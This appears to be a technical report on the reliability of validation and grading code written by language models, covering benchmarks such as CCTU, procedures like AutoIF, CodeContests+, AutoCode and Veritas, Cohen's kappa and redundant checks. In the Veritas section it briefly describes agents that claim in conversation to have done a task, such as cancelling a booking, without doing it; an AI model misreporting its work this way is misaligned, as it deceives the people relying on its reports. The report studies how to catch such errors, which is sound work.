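# Reliability of validation and grading code written by language models

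## Validation code written by language models: terms and a first case

A validator is a program that evaluates the work of a language model. It may read the model's output, such as an essay or a software patch. If the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools such as a command line or a booking system, the validator may also read the state the agent leaves behind. It returns pass or fail, or in some designs a score. Validators are also called verifiers, graders or verification functions, and competitive programmers call them checkers. Checking the instruction "answer in fewer than 100 words" takes a line or two of code, but checking "refund the second ticket and leave the rest of the booking alone" requires comparing the airline's database before and after the agent acted.

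People used to write these programs by hand, but language models now write many of them, sometimes thousands for a single project. Few people look at the verdicts, which makes faults in the programs hard to notice, because a wrong verdict looks like a failure or success of the model under test.

A *constraint* is a requirement that the task states, and a *check* is one condition that the validator's code tests. A *candidate* is one attempt at the task. Many tasks come with a *reference solution*, which the task's author supplies and takes to be correct. An *aggregation rule* combines the results of several checks into one verdict. Requiring every check to pass is a strict rule, while a weighted sum is more lenient. Ideally the checks cover every constraint and test nothing else, but they often match the constraints poorly. A *redundant check* tests a condition that another check already covers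 wholly or mostly. *Contradictory constraints* are requirements, or checks, that no single candidate can satisfy together.

Writing a validator is in one respect harder than doing the task. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerifierBench*, a benchmark for writing validators, that a solver needs only one valid solution, whereas a validator must accept all valid solutions and reject invalid ones. The validator's author has to separate what the task requires from what it leaves open, and task descriptions rarely say which is which.

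### Uses and costs

For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell training tasks. They list benchmarking, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as three uses for a task with a grader.

In a benchmark, the validator's verdicts add up to the published score. In fine-tuning, a model produces many responses, and the ones that pass the validator become training examples. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, described an early version in which language models wrote the instructions, the code to check responses to them, and tests for that code. More recently, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, had a model write a separate function for each constraint and counted a response as a positive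 example only if it passed every function.

Reinforcement learning is the largest of the three uses. The model attempts a task many times, the validator scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the successful strategies more likely. One start-up employee told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gives a detailed account of the practice in its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). There an agent built 1,827 simulated environments with 4,417 tasks, and for each task it wrote both a solution and a verification function in Python. When the solution failed verification, the agent changed one or the other until they agreed. (Agreement of this kind shows that the two functions are consistent. Both can still misread the task.)

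DeepSeek's sample task shows why validation code has to be specific to its task. A traveller wants a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser for cheaper hotels. A short program can check a finished itinerary, even though finding one that fits takes a long search, but the program works only for this task. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Veritas*, a study of how to generate validators automatically, that earlier training on verifiable answers could use one fixed checker for a whole dataset. Tasks like the itinerary each need a new validator. Zhang and colleagues add that most tasks taken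 from real-world use come without one and can't be used for training until someone writes it.

Building tasks and their evaluation scripts by hand is slow. For *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, 20 experts built 138 tasks and wrote evaluation scripts for each. A separate panel of four reviewed everything and sent a task back whenever any expert disagreed. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a training task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that quality control is more of a bottleneck than the supply of experts.

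Automation lowers the cost of this work. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent constructed the benchmark and people did only the quality review. Each accepted task cost about $35 to $40 and took one to two hours. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, generated verification code for 10,000 tasks at an average of $2.21 per hundred samples. This last figure covers only verification code, not whole tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to explain why developers have moved toward automation.

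The saving may be smaller than it appears, for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues have a second language model make the final decision after reading the code's findings and the record of what the agent did. They do this because they think rigid code misjudges too many cases in which the simulated environment has malfunctioned. Second, Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses around $2,400 of computing per task. If that is roughly right, a bad validator can waste more money than it saved.

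### The CCTU benchmark

Few projects have published figures on how much correction model-written validation code needs. One that has is CCTU, a benchmark that Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built mostly at Fudan University. In each of its 200 tasks, a model must answer a question using software tools while obeying a set of restrictions.

There are twelve types of restriction. Some limit resources, such as the number of interaction rounds or tool calls. Others fix the order in which the model must call certain tools, or require it to call two in the same step. A third group enforces the tools' specifications, so calling a nonexistent tool or omitting a required parameter counts as a violation. The rest govern the length, format and content of the final answer. Each task has between 4 and 12 of these types, with an average of seven. In one task, the model must determine whether the telephone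 is older than a certain monument, which it has to identify through a chain of look-ups. It has at most 20 rounds. It may use the tool for identifying philosophers only once, and must use it before the tool for historical figures. Its final answer must end with a full stop.

The validator runs after every step the model takes. If it finds a violation, it sends back a message describing the fault, and the model can try again. Ye and colleagues report two scores, both with an "all must pass" rule. The solve rate counts a task if the model answered every part of the question and met every constraint, even if it had to correct itself along the way. The perfect solve rate allows no violation at any point, and the best model, GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, scored 18.17% on it. Because each task has seven types of constraint and the model must satisfy them all, one faulty check can decide the result.

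Nearly all of the construction fell to Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba that Ye and colleagues chose because it performed well at low cost. They started from 200 questions in an earlier dataset, each with a set of working tools. For each question the process ran as follows:

1. Qwen3-32B produced a correct solution, with the source code of the tools in view. This became the reference solution, false starts included.
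2. For each constraint type outside the tool-specification group, a coin toss decided whether the model should add a constraint of that type. The model had to word it so that the reference solution would still comply. Fixed rules excluded some combinations, such as an order of tool calls in a question that needs only one call.
3. The model read the result for conflicts, and went back to revise until it found none.
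4. It wrote a background description for the task and merged the constraints into it.
5. It produced the validation code.

Ye and colleagues describe the last step as generating executable code for each constraint, but the prompts in their appendix show that the model, Qwen3-32B, wrote Python functions for only two of the twelve constraint types, format and content. For seven other types, it read the constraint and filled in a small record, such as the minimum and maximum number of words, and shared code applied those limits. For the remaining three, which enforce tool specifications, the same fixed code served every task. "Model-written check" can therefore mean either a number that a model copied into a record or a program that it wrote, and a program can go wrong in many more ways.

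### What the reviewers changed

Six graduate students in computer science then reviewed the whole benchmark over three weeks, each working independently. One student read a task and corrected whatever seemed wrong, then another read the result. Revision ended when two students in a row found no fault. They applied this procedure separately to the task data (the wording of the question and its constraints) and the validation code.

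| | Tasks revised in one round | Tasks revised in two rounds | Total, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation code | 19 | 35 | 54 |
| Task data | 38 | 6 | 44 |

A reader thought the validation code needed changing in more than a quarter of the tasks. Ye and colleagues interpret the table favourably, writing that more than 70% of the data needed no manual intervention and nothing needed more than two rounds. That is true of each kind of review separately, but they do not report how many tasks had both faulty data and faulty code. The number of tasks that needed no changes could be anywhere from 102 (about half) if no task had both faults to 146 if all 44 tasks with faulty data were among the 54 with faulty code.

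Most faults in the task data took one round to fix, but 35 of the 54 tasks with faulty code (about two in three) needed a second round because a later reader still found something to change after the first correction. Either the first reader had missed a fault or the repair had introduced one. Either way, a single review would have left bad code in the benchmark, and a third or fourth reader might have found more.

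The 54 are tasks, each with several checks, so the share of faulty checks is unknown. Qwen3-32B freely composed at most two functions per task, so at most 400 in all. If the faults lay mainly in those functions, as they do in both code examples that Ye and colleagues print, then more than one in eight of the functions was faulty, since each of the 54 tasks would have at least one bad function. Ye and colleagues attribute the higher revision rate for code to the choice of Qwen3-32B, which does not specialize in programming. It is also a 2025 model, well behind the best models of late 2026, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs.

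Ye and colleagues sort the faults by type but do not give the number of cases of each. In the task data, they found constraints that conflicted with each other, with the structure of the question or with the tools. In the code, they found overly strict checks and redundant logic, such as a format check that also counted words when a separate check already did.

Their example of a check that was too strict concerns Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text in which a hash sign marks a heading and asterisks mark bold or italic type. The constraint required a response in Markdown that correctly used features "such as headings, lists, bold/italic text", and it also listed links and blocks of code. The function that Qwen3-32B wrote checked for a heading, a list and emphasis (bold or italics), and then checked that the emphasis markers came in pairs. It failed any response in which one of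 these was missing or malformed, so a response had to contain all three. A tidy bulleted list with the key names in bold would fail because it had no heading. Many CCTU questions ask for a single name or date, and it is absurd to require a heading, a list and emphasis in those answers.

The words "such as" introduce examples, but the code turned three of the examples into requirements. The validator can therefore fail a correct candidate, which is called a *false rejection*. In CCTU the model can partly recover, because the validator reports what is missing and the model can add the unnecessary heading and try again. But the retry uses another round of interaction, and the model can no longer get a perfect score on that task.

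The students rewrote the function so that any one of the three elements is enough, and kept the test for unpaired markers. The new version is much better, but even after this review it departs from the constraint in two places. It looks only for headings, lists and emphasis, so a response whose only Markdown is a link or a block of code will fail, although the constraint names both. A page of plain text with one word in bold will pass, and it is at least debatable whether that satisfies a demand for a response formatted in Markdown throughout. This is one example, and Ye and colleagues chose it to illustrate a successful repair, but it suggests that agreement between two consecutive readers is a modest standard, because both can easily overlook the same thing.

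The larger limitation is that the students only corrected code. Nobody graded a sample of model outputs by hand and compared the grades with the validator's verdicts. The 54 revisions record faults that readers noticed, but not how many verdicts each fault changed, which may range from none to many. Neither type of code defect is a check that is too lenient, and the reason is unclear. Qwen3-32B may rarely have written such checks, or the students may have overlooked them, since a missing condition is harder to notice than an over-strict one that appears in the code.

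### Measuring a validator's errors

To measure the accuracy of a validator's verdicts, we need *labels*, which are verdicts we treat as true. Labels can come from a person or from a program we have good reason to trust. A validator can make two kinds of error: a false rejection, as the Markdown check did, or a *false acceptance*, in which it passes a wrong candidate.

Suppose people grade 100 outputs and pass 60. The validator accepts 45 of those 60 and 4 of the 40 that people failed.

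| | Validator passes | Validator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| People fail | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

The validator accepts 75% of the correct work (45 of 60) and rejects 90% of the wrong work (36 of 40), which leaves 15 false rejections and 4 false acceptances. The pass rate based on the validator alone is therefore 49%, while the true rate is 60%.

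The pass rate alone is a bad guide to quality, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. If the validator had made 15 false acceptances along with its 15 false rejections, it would have reported the true pass rate of 60% while being wrong about 30 outputs. Such errors might be tolerable in a benchmark that only ranks models, provided that they fall evenly on all the models, but in a training set they would be 30 bad examples.

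Simple agreement has a different weakness. Here the validator and the people agree on 81 outputs of 100, which sounds respectable until one notices that a validator that passed everything without looking would agree on 60. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. In the pass/fail form that Zhang and colleagues use, it is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = p_V · p_L + (1 − p_V)(1 − p_L).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, p_V is the share of outputs that the validator passes, and p_L is the share that the labels pass. The term p_e is the agreement one would expect if the validator handed out the same number of passes at random. In the example p_o is 0.81, p_V is 0.49 and p_L is 0.60. The expected agreement is 0.49 × 0.60 + 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.498, so that

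κ = (0.81 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.62.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. The validator that passes everything would have a kappa of 0. The validator with 15 errors of each kind would have a kappa of 0.38, even though its pass rate was exactly right.

Kappa counts false rejections and false acceptances alike, so it cannot show which error a validator makes more often. It is better to report the two rates as well. Yin and colleagues report acceptance and rejection separately. Mistakes in the labels also affect kappa. Zhang and colleagues take their labels from the official validators of existing benchmarks, after removing tasks and candidates on which those validators proved unreliable. Kappa against such labels measures agreement with another program, which may not agree with people.

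Finally, kappa depends on how much of the work is correct. Suppose the same validator, with the same rates of 75% and 90%, is applied to harder tasks on which only 100 outputs in 1,000 are right. It accepts 75 of the correct outputs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, and its kappa drops from 0.62 to 0.50. More than half of the outputs it accepts are now wrong, compared with 4 in 49 before. A developer who tested the validator on easy tasks and then used it to filter answers to hard ones would get a much larger share of wrong answers than the test suggested. This is one reason for *calibration*, which means measuring a validator's verdicts against human labels and then adjusting either the validator or the scores reported from it. The human labels have to come from the kind of work that the validator will actually judge.

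## How a language model is made to write a validator

The simplest way to get a validator from a language model is to show it the task and ask for a program that returns pass or fail. CCTU did little more than this and relied on students to find the mistakes afterwards. That much manual review is too expensive for a developer who needs thousands of validators, so most procedures add automatic filters that discard or repair bad code first. The procedures differ in what the model is given while it writes and in what the filters compare its code with.

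### Functions tested against the model's own cases

AutoIF, a 2024 procedure by Dong and colleagues, handles short instructions about the form of a reply, such as a length limit or a banned letter. They wrote a small set of instructions by hand, each with a single constraint, and had a model rewrite them many times to enlarge the set. For each instruction, they then asked the model for a Python function named `evaluate` and three test cases, each consisting of an invented reply and the verdict the function should return for it. They gave the model only the instruction, without a user's question or a real reply.

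They repeated this request many times, which gave them a pool of functions and a pool of test cases for each instruction, and ran every function on every case. Four rules decided what stayed:

- A function had to compile.
- A function had to return the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases.
- A test case had to receive its expected verdict from more than half of the functions.
- An instruction needed at least one surviving function and one surviving test case.

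A further filter, called back-translation, tested whether a function still meant the same as the instruction. The model read the code and wrote down the instruction that it appeared to implement. A small separate model, trained to compare sentences, then labelled the relation between the original and the new wording as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Dong and colleagues discarded only the contradictions, which were about 15%. They give no such share for the four rules. (Their paper also reports a "pass rate" of 26% to 34%, but that figure measures how well finished replies matched users' questions, and says nothing about the functions.)

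These filters are loose enough that a function can be wrong on nearly half of the cases and still pass. Back-translation also misses some errors, because it uses the original instruction as the premise of the comparison and rejects only contradictions. If the instruction is "under twenty words" and the function allows twenty, the new wording will be something like "at most twenty words", which the instruction entails. More generally, the instruction entails a function that is too lenient and is neutral towards one that is too strict, so the filter rejects neither.

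The twenty-word case is one of five examples that Dong and colleagues print to show what their data looks like. Another is an instruction to write five lines of verse that rhyme AABBA. Its validation function takes the last character of each line and checks that the first three are the same, the last two are the same, and the two groups differ. That is the pattern AAABB, and the last character of a line of verse is usually a punctuation mark. The poem printed with the function rhymes "bright" with "might" and ends its other three lines with "false", "horse" and "course", which is not AABBA. It passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops.

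The filters still help somewhat. Dong and colleagues trained a small model on the resulting data and tested it on IFEval, a separate benchmark of instructions that code can check. The model followed every instruction in 46.6% of the prompts. The score fell by 1.6 points when they left out testing the functions against cases, and by 0.8 points when they left out back-translation. This evidence is indirect because the scores measure the trained model's performance, not the accuracy of the functions.

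### Checkers for problems with several right answers

In competitive programming, the candidate is a program. A judging system runs it on a set of test inputs and compares each output with a stored answer. This comparison can reject correct outputs when a problem has more than one right answer, as about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, do. For example, a problem might ask for an order in which to do *n* jobs, some of which must precede others. If few jobs depend on each other, the number of valid orders can approach *n*!, far too many to store. Such problems need a checker that determines whether an output is valid.

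In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided the work among three language model agents. The first writes a program that generates test inputs, along with about 20 commands for running it at different sizes. The second writes a program that tests whether each input obeys the limits in the problem statement and, if it does not, returns an error message to the first agent. Contest organisers call this program a validator, but this report calls it an input tester to distinguish it from programs that judge candidates. The third agent supplies the checker. The stored answers come from a solution already known to be correct.

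Validators matter because a correct program may crash or print nonsense when given an illegal input, and the judging system then rejects the program. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran their validators on 1.18 million test cases in CodeContests, an older dataset whose builders had made new inputs by randomly altering existing ones, and only 67.1% passed.

The checker agent writes its own program only when it decides that a problem has several right answers. Otherwise, it picks one of eight ready-made checkers, such as one that compares decimal numbers within a tolerance. A program the agent writes is tested only on the worked example in the problem statement, with the example's output used as both the candidate's output and the stored answer. A checker that fails this test is sent back for correction.

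This test catches a checker that rejects the printed answer, but very little else. A program that accepts every output would pass, and so would one that only compares the output with the stored answer, which is the behaviour a custom checker is supposed to replace. Wang, Liu and colleagues observe that the agent errs mostly on problems with several correct answers, usually by rejecting a correct one. One example with two identical outputs is poorly suited to finding that fault.

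Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, test their checkers harder. The model writes 40 test cases, each with an input, the reference solution's correct output, a plausible output that may be wrong, and the verdict the checker should return. It then writes three candidate checkers, and *AutoCode* keeps the one that returns the expected verdict most often. It selects input testers in a similar way, using 10 legal inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule. In one problem, for example, the input is legal only if a line of a given length fits inside a box. In a 4 by 4 box, a length of 5 is legal and 6 is not, because the diagonal is about 5.66.

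Selecting the best candidate seems to add little, at least with a strong model. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to build test packages for 720 recent Codeforces problems and compared their verdicts with the official ones on programs written by language models. The complete packages wrongly rejected 1.2% of the correct programs, compared with 1.3% without the selection of input testers and 1.4% without the selection of checkers. The margin of error is 0.3 points, so both differences could be noise. Perhaps GPT-5 writes checkers so reliably that any of the three candidates would do, or perhaps the 40 test cases it writes are not enough to distinguish good checkers from bad ones. The overall agreement of 98.7% with official verdicts does not show which explanation is right, because it measures whole packages and most of the problems do not need a complicated checker.

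In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) first give a model the problem statement, the input and output formats and the examples. The model decides whether the problem needs a custom checker and, if so, writes one in Python. They then give the code and the problem to a model again, with instructions to review the code for faults and return a corrected version. The reviewer only reads the code and does not run it.

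Fu and colleagues report that the review improved the pass rate by 27.5%, which is a relative increase. They took 700 problems that need a custom checker, generated 100 test cases for each, and called a checker valid if it passed more than 95 of them. The number of valid checkers rose from 334 before the review to 426 after it, or from 48% to 61% of all problems, a gain of 13 percentage points. Nearly two in five problems still had no valid checker.

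Even the 61% is hard to interpret, because Fu and colleagues do not say whether the 100 cases include wrong outputs. If all 100 are correct, a checker that accepts everything would count as valid. Fu and colleagues write that the review mainly made validity checks stricter and numerical tolerances more reasonable. Stricter checks could not have raised the pass rate on correct outputs, so if all the cases are correct, the gain must have come from the tolerances or from fixing code that had crashed.

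All three of these designs give the checker a stored answer to consult. *Solvita* (2026) instead instructs the model to write a checker that does not read the stored answer. For a problem with one right answer, the checker computes that answer by a slow but simple method on small inputs. For a problem with several, it tests the output against the conditions in the problem statement. This protects the checker from a wrong reference solution but deprives it of useful evidence. When the problem asks for the best possible value, the checker also has to solve the problem itself.

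*ScaleBox* (2026) relies more on the stored answer. It passes any output that matches this answer exactly and runs the checker only on the rest. A faulty checker therefore cannot reject the stored answer, but it can still reject other correct answers or accept wrong ones that a plain comparison would have rejected.

### Writing a validator without an answer

Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance built Veritas for the many agent tasks that come without a reference solution. Veritas is a harness, the software around a language model that gives it instructions, files and tools. The model receives the task statement and the starting state of the environment, which it can explore. It sees no reference solution, official tests or past attempts at the task.

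Much of the evaluation uses τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a bank. The model must write a function that takes the conversation and the database before and after it, and returns true or false. Every harness in the comparison receives this description of the interface, and Veritas adds three things to it.

The **evidence header** is a list, at the top of the prompt, of everything the validator will be able to see when it runs. Every check must rest on something in the list, and the model must leave a requirement unchecked if nothing in the list can show whether the candidate met it. If the databases can settle a question, the validator must rely on them even when the conversation contradicts them, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

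In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. Zhang and colleagues removed the verification step from a correct run. OpenCode, the coding agent that Veritas is built on, produced a validator that accepted the altered run because the customer's date of birth still appeared in the conversation. The validator from Veritas checked for the record and failed the run because it was missing.

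A task statement seldom repeats the policies that govern the job, so the model draws on a library of 19,603 rules. Most are on finance and law, with 77 for airlines and 698 for banking. The model searches the library like a folder of files and uses only the rules that apply. It uses the library only when the validator will see the conversation, because the rules mostly concern what an agent should do or say.

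One airline customer, a silver member travelling in basic economy, wanted to use all her free baggage allowance. Without the library, the Claude Code harness looked through existing bookings in that class, found no bags on any of them and wrote a check for zero bags. The check rejected a correct booking with one bag. With the library, the same harness found that silver members in ordinary economy get two free bags, and correctly guessed that basic economy allows one fewer. The airline rules come from other tasks in τ²-bench, and the banking rules are titles of the benchmark's own policy documents, so a developer working in a new field would have to find an equivalent source.

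**The authoring principles.** A programmer normally finds mistakes by running tests, but here there is nothing to run the validator on. Nine instructions, the same for every task, are meant to compensate:

1. Infer the expected outcome from the task, without a reference answer.
2. Judge observable results, and leave details of implementation open.
3. Fail a candidate that did nothing, did the wrong thing or only claims success.
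4. Pass a correct candidate whatever its wording, order or format.
5. Never write a validator that always passes or always fails, or one that hides a failed check.
6. Do not use the network or look for official tests and answers.
7. Tolerate malformed input, and always deliver a file.
8. In each check, use the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong.
9. Before finishing, confirm that the file is in the right place, loads and contains the required function.

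The third and fourth principles conflict, and the model uses the eighth to decide between them. Before writing a check, the model must ask whether a correct candidate in a different but equivalent form would pass it. The Markdown check in CCTU would have rejected such candidates because it required a heading, a list and emphasis all at once.

A task in TB-Science, a benchmark of scientific work, shows how a model can write a validator without being given the correct answers. The agent must write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment contains only signals from a healthy plate and a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. OpenCode's validator ran the agent's program on the healthy signals, where no answer can be wrong, so it accepted the placeholder. Veritas's validator altered the signals to imitate damage at three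 points it chose, and required the program to locate each one to within 3 centimetres. The placeholder failed and the reference solution passed.

This only works if the model can construct an input whose answer it knows. In a task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent must predict which positions in six proteins have an unnamed feature. The models in two other harnesses guessed the answer and wrote validators that required an exact match. These validators rejected the reference solution. Veritas's validators checked the format and required every predicted position to hold the amino acid cysteine, as in all the training examples. They accepted the reference solution but could also accept a wrong answer that listed only cysteines, though no candidate in the test was such an answer.

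After the model has finished, a probe tests the file. On Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, the probe runs the validator in the task's environment before anyone has done any work, so the validator should fail. If it crashes or returns a pass, the model gets the error report and one chance to write a new version. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes the probe. On τ²-bench, the probe only checks that the file exists and loads. Every harness in the comparison has the same probe and repair.

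### The effect of the harness

Zhang and colleagues ran eight harnesses with the same model, GLM-5.2, on 58 tasks from τ²-bench, and compared the resulting validators with the official ones on 166 candidates. They counted a missing verdict as an error.

| Harness | Kappa on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.16 |
| Terminus 2 | 0.19 |
| pi | 0.24 |
| Hermes | 0.29 |
| OpenCode | 0.56 |
| Codex CLI | 0.69 |
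| Claude Code | 0.73 |
| Veritas | 0.79 |

Kappa varied widely among the seven ordinary harnesses, even though the model and task materials were identical. The four with the highest kappa each delivered a validator for every task, so the differences among them come entirely from the validators' judgements. Missing files may explain part of the low scores at the top of the table.

Veritas's lead over Claude Code is less secure, since it is 0.06 and two runs of Claude Code in the same configuration differed by 0.08. Adding Veritas's three parts to Claude Code lowered its kappa on τ²-bench to 0.69, although adding them to Codex CLI raised Codex CLI's kappa to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues also developed the three parts on these tasks. The better evidence comes from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, which they added only after settling the design. Veritas led the best ordinary harness by 0.08 on Terminal-Bench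 and 0.07 on TB-Science. With GPT-5.6-sol, however, OpenAI's Codex CLI beat Veritas on both of these benchmarks and on SWE-bench Verified, where the validator tests fixes for bugs in real software. A strong model in its maker's harness may need less of the guidance that Veritas provides.

Removing one part of Veritas at a time gave the following results on τ²-bench:

| Configuration | Kappa |
|---|---|
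| All three parts | 0.79 |
| Without the evidence header | 0.73 |
| Without the rule library | 0.47 |
| Without the authoring principles | 0.25 |
| None of the three (OpenCode) | 0.56 |

Without the principles, the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct candidates. It had information about what evidence would be available and which policies might apply, and it turned this into extra conditions that a correct candidate could fail. The result was far worse than with no help. Removing the library also made the harness perform worse than plain OpenCode, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. These are mostly single runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but a drop from 0.79 to 0.25 is much larger than the measured variation between runs.

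The principles matter less on SWE-bench Verified, where removing them lowered the score by only 0.03. A bug report usually specifies what should happen after the fix, which leaves less room for invented conditions than a customer's request does.

### When one model writes the code and its tests

Several of these procedures are partly circular. A model that misunderstands a task may build the same misunderstanding into its validator and then write tests that the validator passes. DeepSeek's agent, which revised its solution and its verification function until they agreed, could fail in the same way.

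Sampling more functions helps with some errors but not others. Suppose a model writes nine functions for an instruction, and each has a 20% chance of misjudging a certain kind of reply. If the errors are independent, a majority of the nine will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if the errors come from how the model reads the instruction, the functions will tend to be wrong together. If they are always wrong together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, however many functions the model writes.

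A vote can remove the evidence of a mistake. Suppose most of the functions that check for "under twenty words", like the one Dong and colleagues printed, accept a reply of exactly twenty. A test case with a twenty-word reply and the expected verdict "false" is correct, but most of the functions return "true" for it. Under the AutoIF rules, the test case is discarded and the functions are kept.

The remedy is evidence that does not depend on the model's reading of the task. The procedures bring in very different amounts of it.

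| Procedure | Test of the validator before use | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Test cases and back-translation from the same model | Almost none: a separate model compares two wordings |
| Fu and colleagues | A second reading by a model | None in the review itself |
| Zhou and colleagues | 40 test cases from the model | Correct outputs from a reference solution, but the model supplies the expected verdicts |
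| Wang, Liu and colleagues | The worked example in the problem statement | One answer known to be right |
| Zhang and colleagues | The probe | On some benchmarks, a starting state known to be wrong; also the rule library |

Some of them use outside evidence at other stages. Fu and colleagues keep a test input only if two solutions already known to be correct agree on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues ran their finished test packages on 1.72 million contestant submissions with their original verdicts, and marked the problems on which the packages did well. Official verdicts also influenced Veritas indirectly. Zhang and colleagues tried 32 rounds of changes to the harness and kept those that improved agreement with the verdicts on a set of validation tasks. The model is given no labels when it writes a validator, but the eighth and ninth principles in its instructions came from this process.

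Even a small amount of outside evidence, such as a reference solution, can help select a judging program. For interactive problems, in which the candidate exchanges messages with the judging program, Zhou and colleagues have the model introduce small errors into the reference solution, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". They then choose the judging program that accepts the original and rejects the most altered copies. The reference solution provides an example of a correct candidate, so the model does not have to decide from scratch what one looks like. The method's weakness is that some altered copies are still correct, and an overly strict judging program gets credit for rejecting them.

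Another approach is to have a model attack the checker. *CodeHacker* (2026) prompts a model to look for an invalid output that the checker accepts and a valid output, different from the stored one, that it rejects. This is a better way to search for faults than asking for a general review, because every claim comes with an example that can be run. But running the example only shows whether the checker accepts it. Someone still has to establish whether the output is valid, and if the same model decides, the test is circular again.

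Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than one would hope. Zhou and colleagues asked human experts and models to rate the quality of newly written programming problems. The ratings of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had a correlation of 0.72, but the correlation between o3 and the human experts was 0.07. This shows that two models can agree closely with each other when neither agrees with people. It is only weak evidence of how often two models misread the same constraint, because rating the quality of a problem is a much vaguer task than checking an output.

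Zhang and colleagues also tried testing each validator on synthetic wrong candidates before delivering it. The change did not meet their standard for a reliable improvement, and they dropped it. One likely reason is that their validators err mainly by rejecting correct work. Detecting that error requires a correct candidate, preferably one that looks different from what the model expected, and none is available when Veritas writes a validator.

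## Redundant checks and how they are removed

The CCTU reviewers found a redundant word count in a function that Qwen3-32B wrote to test whether a response was a valid JSON object (data written as fields, each with a name and a value). After checking the format, the function rejected any response with fewer than 10 words or more than 30.

The repetition seems to have come from the prompts. Ye and colleagues asked the model for the length limits in one request and for the format and content functions in another. The second request told the model to focus on format and content, but it also contained the user's whole query, including the word limit, which is apparently why the model enforced the limit again. Showing the model only the format constraint would probably have avoided this, but a model that isn't shown the other constraints may write a check that conflicts with them.

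The reviewers deleted the word-count check, partly to "prevent duplicate penalization". A duplicate check adds a penalty under some aggregation rules but not others.

| Aggregation rule | Only the length check counts words | The format check counts them too |
|---|---|---|
| All seven must pass | Fail | Fail |
| At least six must pass | Pass | Fail |
| Average of the seven | 6/7 = 0.86 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

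If a response must pass every check, as in CCTU, an exact duplicate of a check doesn't affect whether it passes, because any response that fails the duplicate has already failed the original. A duplicate could still distort the breakdown of violations by type that Ye and colleagues publish, since one length error would also be counted as a format error.

If the score is an average of the checks, the length error lowers it by two sevenths instead of one seventh. A model trained on this score would gain twice as much from fixing its length as from fixing any other fault, although nobody decided that length should matter more.

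### When the copies differ

The word count in the format function was not quite a duplicate, because it covered only the values of the JSON object, whereas the length constraint covers the entire response, including field names. For example, an object with two one-word field names and nine words of values has eleven words and satisfies a minimum of ten, but the format function would count nine and reject it. The deleted code could therefore cause false rejections even when all checks had to pass.

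Hyphens cause the same trouble. Suppose one function splits a text at spaces, so that "well-known" is one word, and another also splits at hyphens, so that it is two. If the limit is 100 words, a text with 98 words by the first count and five such compounds has 103 by the second, and fails. If the task asks for exactly 50 words, the two counts agree only on texts without hyphenated words, so the pair enforces a ban on hyphens that appears nowhere in the task. (If the two copies have limits that exclude each other, no text can pass, and the checks are contradictory.)

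Under an "all must pass" rule, every check adds its own false rejections, not just the near-duplicates. If seven checks each pass 95% of correct work and their errors are independent, the validator rejects about 30% of correct work (1 − 0.95⁷). To pass 95% of correct work overall, each check would have to pass about 99.3% of it.

The 70% figure assumes that the checks err independently, and the true figure can be higher or lower. The validator passes 95% of correct work if all seven checks err on the same candidates, and 65% if no two err on the same candidate. An exact duplicate of a check is harmless because it makes the same errors as the original. A near-duplicate also rejects some correct candidates that the original accepts. There may be very few of these, but they add up in a validator with many near-duplicates.

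### SPADE and the smallest sufficient set

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to remove redundant checks automatically. GPT-4 wrote the checks, called assertions, as Python functions. Some of these functions send a yes-or-no question to a language model, so they are only partly code. The assertions check the outputs of a prompt that a company runs repeatedly on different inputs, such as a prompt for writing notes that recommend films to subscribers.

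SPADE draws its candidate assertions from a developer's edits to the prompt, because each edit hints at a fault the developer has seen. For example, a developer who finds the notes too long might add "Ensure the recommendation note is concise", and later change this to a limit of 100 words. GPT-4 reads one edit at a time, lists the criteria the edit implies and writes functions to test them. SPADE includes instructions that the developer later removed, because developers often shorten a prompt to save money while expecting the same behaviour.

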